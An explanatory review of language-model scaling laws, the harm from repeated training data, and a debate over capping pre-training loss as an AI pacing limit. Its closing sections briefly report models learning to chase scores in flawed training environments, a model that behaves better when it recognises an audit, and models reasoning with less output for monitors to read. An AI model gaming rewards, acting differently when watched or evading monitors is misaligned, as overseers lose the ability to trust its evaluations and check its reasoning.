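Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. It does not account for the compute needed to use the model, which is about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes.

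To match Chinchilla's loss with half the parameters, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens under the refitted formula, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute than training Chinchilla, or roughly 1.8 × 10²³ extra operations. Once trained, it would use 70 billion operations per token instead of 140 billion, so its total compute, including training, would fall below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular assistant can process. It would also need less memory.

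The data and compute needed to match Chinchilla's loss rise quickly as the model shrinks. Halving the size again, to 17.5 billion parameters, would take about 29 trillion tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire loss above E, so no amount of text would be enough. These figures are rough, because overtrained models are among the cases where the additive formula fits worst.

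Researchers were overtraining models before the term existed. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers usually trained small models for longer than was efficient, because of hardware limits. Olmo 3 32B, trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, is a recent example of overtraining. Overtraining lowers loss but may make a model harder to fine-tune.

### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers fit the constants in these laws to data, and they still disagree about why the curves are power laws. One popular explanation, from Michaud and colleagues in 2023, assumes that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the importance of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k², then after a model has learned the first n skills, the total importance of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n. A model with room for ten times as many skills therefore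 has about a tenth of the avoidable loss. A different distribution of skills would give a different exponent. This would also explain how the average loss can fall smoothly even though the model learns individual skills at different times.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks as n^(−g). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They take the strength of this link to fall as n^(−c) for tokens n apart.

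A model can use a link only if it stands out from chance in the training data. Chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√D, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2c)). If c were 1, 100 times more text would let the model use context from 10 times further back. Substituting this distance into the first relationship gives an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−g/(2c)).

The prediction closely matched the results of small transformers trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This match is impressive because the prediction has no adjustable constants. However, it still depends partly on training, because Cagnetta and colleagues could not count every long context in a text and had to estimate g from the losses of trained models. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, and it applies only when data is the bottleneck.

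Loss can also follow a power law when the training data contains none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Each step went to a random neighbour, and neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. For the effect of data, a power-law fit had about 1/24 the squared error of an exponential fit.

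This shows that power laws in the data aren't necessary for scaling laws, but they could still determine the exponents for language. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on text from increasingly simple language models, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models are essentially fixed and only the coefficients, such as A and B, change with the data and architecture. They propose three mechanisms:

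- As a model's predictions become more confident, the softmax makes the gradients shrink, and the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time. If a model reads each token once, the same applies to data.
- A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting error is proportional to one over the width.
- Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, which leaves an error proportional to one over the depth.

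The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so the last two errors shrink as N^(−1/3). If model size and data both grow as C^0.5, where C is compute, the avoidable loss falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 49 times.

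Formulas with these fixed exponents fit the losses of the Pythia models, the Chinchilla models and another set of runs well, and the refitted values of 0.348 and 0.366 are close to 1/3. But the good fit is weak evidence, because formulas with free exponents also fit, and Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how differently equally good fits can behave. Liu and Gore also left out some runs with very little training, arguing that the theory applies only to well-trained models.

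However, the exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues measured did depend on the data, although their models were much simpler. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Building the right symmetries into models of the forces between atoms changed the exponents, whereas studies of different optimisers and other training choices found that shared exponents worked well. Ordinary changes to a transformer plausibly affect mostly the coefficients, but the claim that no realistic change could improve the exponents goes well beyond the evidence.

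### Why larger models keep rare skills

The size term A/N^α does not shrink with more data, which suggests that small models never learn some of what large ones do. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in simple networks trained on 32 regression tasks that occurred at different frequencies. Each network kept the features that reduced its total loss most, which depended on how often a task occurred and how much the feature contributed to it. Narrow networks used their capacity on the common tasks and failed at the rare ones, even though each task was simple enough for them to learn separately.

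To see how this happens during training, the team repeatedly withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. A small network learned part of the task from each batch but lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. A large network had already learned the common tasks so well that their updates were weak. It kept what it had learned about the rare task and added to it with the next batch.

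Huang and colleagues then inserted new tasks into the pre-training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and updates for different tasks interfered less with each other in those models. This is good evidence for the mechanism at moderate scale. The stronger claim, that a small model would fail even with unlimited data, depends on the power law continuing indefinitely, and they acknowledge that it may not.

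A large model with little training and a small overtrained one could therefore have the same average loss but differ in which rare tasks they can do.

### What a scaling law does not predict

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and new data or a new architecture changes its constants. Even E, the predicted loss with unlimited parameters and data, is uncertain, though it looks like a property of language. It is 1.69 in the original fit to the Chinchilla runs and 1.82 in the corrected fit, a difference more than twice the predicted gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

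A lower average loss is also a poor guide to any single ability. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but scored lower on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Predicting benchmark scores from loss requires another step, which adds its own errors.

The formula predicts loss, which is an even less direct measure of a model's propensities. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, so better prediction made almost no difference to toxicity. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent without examples, against 29.5 for Gopher. Chinchilla was also better at working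 out whom a pronoun refers to, but the improvement was 8.3 percentage points for female pronouns and only 3.2 for male ones. The developers could not have predicted from N, D or C which of these behaviours would change.

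## Repeated data: where double descent appears in language models

The scaling laws for loss assume that a model trains on each token about once, but real training text contains repeats. Web pages contain text copied from other pages, deduplication misses some of the copies, and developers deliberately reuse sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia. The model can fit a passage exactly if it recurs often enough, so repetition can bring back the double descent that single-pass training avoids.

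### A small pool repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90 billion of those tokens appeared only once, and the other 10 billion came from repeating a small random sample of the same corpus. The team kept this 10 per cent share fixed and varied the size of the sample. For example, the share could be 1 billion tokens repeated 10 times or 10 million tokens repeated 1,000 times.

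An 800-million-parameter model did worst when about 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of the total) were repeated 100 times. On new text, it then did about as well as a normally trained model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did much less harm.

The number of repeats that did the most damage was lower for larger models. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 repeats, models below 100 million parameters lost little performance, and the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters. A data mixture that looks harmless in small test runs can therefore damage a large model's performance.

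These comparisons use the loss at the end of training. Within a single run, the test loss fell, rose and fell again only in extreme cases, when repeats made up 90 per cent of the training tokens and each passage recurred 100 to 10,000 times. When repeats made up 50 per cent, the test loss levelled off for a long period instead of rising, probably because the unique text kept lowering it. The peaks and plateaus occurred as the loss on the repeated pool approached zero. In effect, the model had reached an interpolation threshold for the repeated data but was still far from one for the rest.

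### Memorising at the expense of everything else

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half that size about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10 per cent at the cost of half its effective size. Its average training loss is then

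0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training pushes the model towards the trade even though it makes predictions on new text worse. The model cannot memorise a large pool that recurs only a few times, and memorising a tiny pool takes little capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where memorising is possible but uses up a large part of the model's capacity.

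Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. GPT-style models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on larger and larger text datasets, models memorised more until this capacity was full. Beyond that dataset size, they began to generalise and retained less about individual examples. Morris and colleagues call this change "grokking", but it appears across datasets of different sizes and need not involve a late jump within one training run.

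By this measure, an 800-million-parameter model can store about 2.9 billion bits. At 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) per token, memorising all 100 billion training tokens would take a hundred times as much, so the model has to generalise. Memorising the most damaging pool would take only about a tenth of the model's capacity, which seems too little to halve its effective size. But the constant depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained only 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers. At that rate the pool would take up nearly half the model's capacity, which fits the explanation much better.

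### The damage to copying

Repeated training data hurt copying far more than it hurt overall prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. When repeats made up only 3 per cent of training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied no better than normal models a third of their size. Their overall test loss matched that of normal models at most 15 per cent smaller.

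Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, also got worse. The team fed the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly the heads attended to the right earlier position. On average, the score matched that of a model 32 per cent smaller. A two-layer model showed the same effect on a paragraph that mentions the Dursleys several times and then uses the invented word "unDursleyish". At the "ley" in this word, a normal model gave the correct token a probability of 68 per cent, while the model trained on repeats gave it 0.4 per cent.

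Copying works on any text, so these results suggest that memorisation displaced a general procedure. The evidence for how this happened is weaker, because when the researchers traced the two-layer model's outputs back to individual heads, they couldn't tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. The disproportionate damage to induction heads appeared only when the share of repeated data was fairly small.

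Some of the harm lasted through later training. In an extreme case, a model pre-trained on 90 per cent repeated data and then fine-tuned on Python code soon forgot the repeated text, but it still did worse than a model trained on the code from scratch. The gap was equivalent to having 1.6 times fewer parameters.

### The cost measured in compute

Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, mostly on several budgets between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. Repeats always made up 10 per cent of the tokens.

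They report the damage as compute-equivalent loss, the share of the training compute that the repeats in effect wasted. To calculate it, they first fitted a scaling law to runs without repetition at 20 tokens per parameter:

L = 2.365 + 664,700/C^0.317

For the 344-million-parameter model, C is 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations and the law gives a loss of 2.93. With the most harmful repetition, the loss was about 3.01. According to the law, a run without repeated data would reach that loss with 67 per cent of the compute, so the compute-equivalent loss is 33 per cent. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, about 10 per cent of the compute would have been wasted, so they must have harmed the model.

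| Parameters | Most harmful repeat count (from the fitted law) | Compute-equivalent loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1,360 | 19% |
| 48 million | 980 | 19% |
| 63 million | 750 | 21% |
| 93 million | 520 | 21% |
| 153 million | 320 | 26% |
| 344 million | 150 | 33% |

The law for the most harmful repeat count is 2.31 × 10¹⁰/N^0.96, so a model ten times larger is harmed most at about a ninth as many repeats. For 800 million parameters it gives 66, reasonably close to the 2022 figure of about 100 given the differences in data and training length. The law cannot hold indefinitely as models grow, because at about 62 billion parameters it puts the worst case at a single reading, which is no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of the trend, not a prediction for very large models.

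The percentages are also less certain than the existence of a peak, because the scaling law's three constants were fitted to six runs, each setting was trained only once, and the peaks are often broad. The largest model was also trained at only one token budget.

For a given model, the most harmful repeat count hardly changed with the length of training. Repeats always made up 10 per cent of the tokens, so at the same repeat count, a run 16 times longer had a pool of repeated text 16 times larger. If the model's storage capacity alone determined the peak, the most harmful pool should have stayed the same size. The number of times the model sees each passage therefore seems to matter in its own right.

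### Duplicates in linear regression

The same peak appears in a linear regression that Chudnovsky and colleagues solved exactly. The response depends on some features that the model cannot see, and these act as noise. Across different examples the noise partly averages out, but copies of one example all carry the same noise. With r copies, its variance is multiplied by r² instead of r. The expected test error is

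s²[1 + tr((U + rV)⁻¹(U + r²V)(U + rV)⁻¹)]

where s² is the variance due to the hidden features, U and V are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

A simplified case shows why very heavy repetition does less harm than moderate repetition. It has 100 visible features and 1,000 training rows, 100 of which are reserved for repeats, and it assumes that the repeated examples point in separate directions in feature space. If the 100 rows hold 100 different examples, the error above s² is about 0.10 s². Ten examples repeated ten times each raise it to 0.13 s², but one example repeated 100 times raises it only to 0.12 s². Each repeated example distorts the fit in only one direction, and by a limited amount, so repeating very few examples cannot add much error.

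In simulations, the most harmful pool size was larger for models with more visible features, as in the language models. The regression has no attention heads and no gradual training, so it cannot explain the damage to copying. But it shows that a peak at an intermediate repeat count can occur without a transformer.

### Repeating the whole corpus

Training on an entire corpus several times is much safer. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters. The largest model, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens once. Scores on language tasks did not differ significantly for up to about four passes.

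They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing the number of training tokens, D, with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. (A matching formula discounts parameters beyond what the data can support.) With 44 billion unique tokens and four passes, R is 3 and D′ is about 164 billion, or 93 per cent of the 176 billion tokens read. After 16 passes, the 704 billion tokens read are equivalent to only about 460 billion fresh ones. D′ never exceeds 16 times the unique data, however many passes follow.

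In this formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but can't raise the loss. But in actual runs with 44 passes, the loss rose midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularisation would prevent this.

### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested that expectation by assuming unlimited compute and training models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of passes for each size.

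The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The loss fell steadily with model size when weight decay, learning rate and number of passes were tuned, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. This matches regression theory, in which a well-tuned penalty removes the double descent peak.

Kim and colleagues got still better results from ensembles, in which they averaged the logits of several models that differed only in their random seeds. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single model, so each member overfitted more. This makes sense if much of the overfitting differs from seed to seed and cancels in the average.

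For an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, the estimated loss was 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match. That figure depends on two successive extrapolations, but the standard recipe would still need 3.75 times as much data to match the best ensemble that was trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. A new 300-million-parameter model trained on the original data plus text generated by an eight-model ensemble kept 83 per cent of that ensemble's improvement, so the final model doesn't have to be huge.

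Strong weight decay might also protect against a small, heavily repeated pool, but the experiments on such pools don't show whether it does. Hernandez and colleagues did not vary regularisation, and Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Their estimates of the damage from repetition may therefore be too high for a carefully regularised model.

### Laws that allow repetition to do harm

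Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the Chinchilla law, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

penalty = P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. P was 0.023 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.007 with a weight decay of 1.0, a reduction of about 70 per cent. For a model with as many parameters as unique tokens, five passes (R = 4) would add about 0.09 nats in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Stronger weight decay raises the loss when the model reads everything once, which helps to explain why developers normally use less.

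The ratio N/U also helps reconcile the earlier results. The 8.7-billion-parameter model that repeated its data with almost no harm to its performance had about 0.2 parameters per unique token, whereas the 1.4-billion-parameter model that overfitted had 7. P does not transfer well, though. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to the 2023 runs, its value was eight times smaller.

When extra compute is available but data is limited, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. The newer advice has better support. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the 2023 paper's use of Chinchilla constants fitted to someone else's runs. Refitting the constants to the 2023 paper's own runs reversed its recommendation. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models recommended under each law,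 using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their 2.2-billion-parameter model, trained for three passes, reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the 950-million-parameter model recommended under the older law, trained for seven. However, their law covers at most 16 passes over a whole corpus, and they note that it does not capture double descent.

A second revision drops the assumption that the effects of model size and data simply add up. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the gap in loss between models trained on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widened as the models grew, whereas the Chinchilla law makes it constant. Xu and colleagues' alternative, SoftQ, is

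L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from model size to data. When fitted to the smaller datasets, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. Both forms have five constants, so SoftQ's lower error does not come from having more constants to fit.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict the next token from both ordinary text and text with some words randomly masked. Masking makes it harder for a model to recognise a memorised passage by its exact wording. Adding this method to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. Using SoftQ, they estimate that the method has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

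Neither law is a reliable guide to training on trillions of tokens. SoftQ predicts a loss of 0.31 nats per token with unlimited parameters and data, while Kim and colleagues' fits predict around 1.9. Differences in tokenisers and text could hardly explain that gap. Both estimates are based on fewer than 2 billion unique tokens, so they are weak evidence of how much a developer with a much larger corpus would gain from training on it again.

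## From pre-training loss to capabilities

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the pre-training losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, which leading developers usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss as log-perplexity on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results.

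Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a modern model's intelligence comes mostly from training a good compressor, and that other methods put this intelligence to use. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a coding scheme can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, storing the held-out code takes 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10. Small gains per token compound over a passage. The gap between GPT-4 and the later model is 0.15 nats per token, which makes the true text of a 100-token passage about 3 million times more probable under the later model.

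### How fast the loss is falling

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The second line depends on a handful of models released within nine months. METR put the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). METR also cautioned that growth in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had not sped up as much.

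Some doubts concern the measurement. In thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. That change, made in 2024, could distort the early part of the curve but would not produce a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely.

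A bend could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the rate since February partly reflects catching up. OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether this is right, because it plots loss against date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

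Anthropic's figures give some support to the catch-up explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. As 机器之心 lists them, the losses fell about 0.02 a year, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.04 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, but Anthropic's rate roughly doubled while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Even the doubling may be too high, because it compares a released model with one that Anthropic had only just trained.

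### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The same disclosures show how far ability can move while the loss stays still. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out GPT-4o and o3, whose losses are almost equal although o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. The table gives the figures for five OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of that index:

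| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. GPT-4.5 had a stronger base model but less reinforcement learning, and it scored below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern: all three had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

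Over longer periods, improvements in the loss and the index have also sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best index score accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pre-training loss was nearly flat then, and thezvi points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

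In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress due to lower pre-training loss from progress due to other changes. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data. He then predicted each finished model's index score from that loss and the release date, which together explained 90 per cent of the variance in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

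About half of recent progress in these models therefore came with no improvement in loss. The release date is a proxy for everything developers learned about post-training in those 18 months, and for anything else that improved. The ratio hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code. This weakens another of Ord's objections, that newer models look better on OpenAI's measure because they train on more code. The ratio could well be different for the leading closed models.

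*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This fits most of the figures, though even the lower bound assumes competent post-training. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly worse on the index (175.8 against 177.4).

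### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a policy proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 early in 2027.

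Loss is useful for this purpose because it covers many abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available to developers before reinforcement learning begins. It is also a better guide than training compute. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ as their threshold. Better algorithms have lowered the compute needed for a given loss so quickly that a fixed compute threshold can miss the most capable models.

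Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but gives three reasons against using it as the limit. First, loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

His second reason is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate decays at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. These changes need not harm the finished model, and customers do not pay for a low pre-training loss. To make a capability index look worse, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

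The third reason is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A flaw in one of the thousands of environments that Anthropic uses for this training can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. As evidence that stronger base models are easier to align, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. From weakest to strongest, their misalignment scores (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

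Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. OpenAI has also found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors will improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

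Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the proposal despite similar worries. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Their example of gaming the limit is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns probability 0 to the first Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but it is less clear how they should judge a developer that switches to predicting several tokens at once.

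They think the bigger problem is overhang. Under a limit on loss, developers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in large runs. If someone stole those algorithms, or a developer abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump. They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit because it would allow more time and give developers a standard to improve on. Ivanov's ratio suggests the limit would at most halve the pace of progress, and would probably slow it by less, since developers would shift their effort to post-training.

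Different tokenisers would be easier to handle. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per byte instead fixes this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test set.

### Forecasting a score from smaller runs

Pachocki expects important new abilities at a certain loss but cannot name them, and researchers have had the same difficulty for years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, again measured on OpenAI's own code.

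OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate:

−average ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. Suppose the left side starts at 4 and halves with each step up in compute. For a single problem, the pass rate then goes from 2 per cent to 14, 37, 61 and 78 per cent. The quantity on the left follows a simple power law throughout, although the pass rate itself rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

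OpenAI left out problems that the small models never solved, because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is not finite when the rate is zero. It sorted the rest by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The forecast shows that some abilities are predictable across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it covers one kind of task and excludes the problems where advance warning would be most useful.

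### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models trained with up to about 10²² operations scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On the exam questions in MMLU, several model families did no better than guessing until the models were far larger.

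Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
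|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A modest rise in per-token accuracy, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises the exact-match score from 0.11 to 0.60. If someone plotted only the exact-match score for a few model sizes, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined on the benchmark collection BIG-bench appeared under either exact match or a metric that gave credit only when the correct option had the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many edits would turn each answer into the right one, the improvement with scale became gradual. They also made image networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a strict enough metric.

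This explains a large share of the reported jumps, but the jumps can still be important. A ten-step calculation with one wrong step is usually useless, so the exact-match score may be what matters to a user or to someone assessing a danger. It therefore makes sense to track a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, before the exact-match score begins to move, although this only works for abilities that someone has thought to test.

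Some jumps remain even under a smoother measure. The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss itself, and the jumps that Chen and colleagues found in BERT remained when they used continuous measures.

### Thresholds in the loss

Capabilities are somewhat easier to understand when scores are plotted against pre-training loss instead of model size. Du et al. (2024) pre-trained language models of several sizes and tracked their scores on 12 datasets during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text. The open LLaMA and Pythia models showed the same relationship.

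On some of the tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The threshold was the same for all these tasks. It remained when the team used continuous metrics, which is evidence against the idea that every emergent ability is an artefact of scoring. The threshold also helps explain why parameter count predicts performance so poorly, since two models of the same size can be on opposite sides of it.

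The result does not conflict with the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because Du and colleagues compared base models, and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning. But the threshold is specific to one tokeniser and one mixture of text, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.70 on OpenAI's code. Researchers also found it only after training models that crossed it, and there was no sign in the earlier scores that improvement was near.

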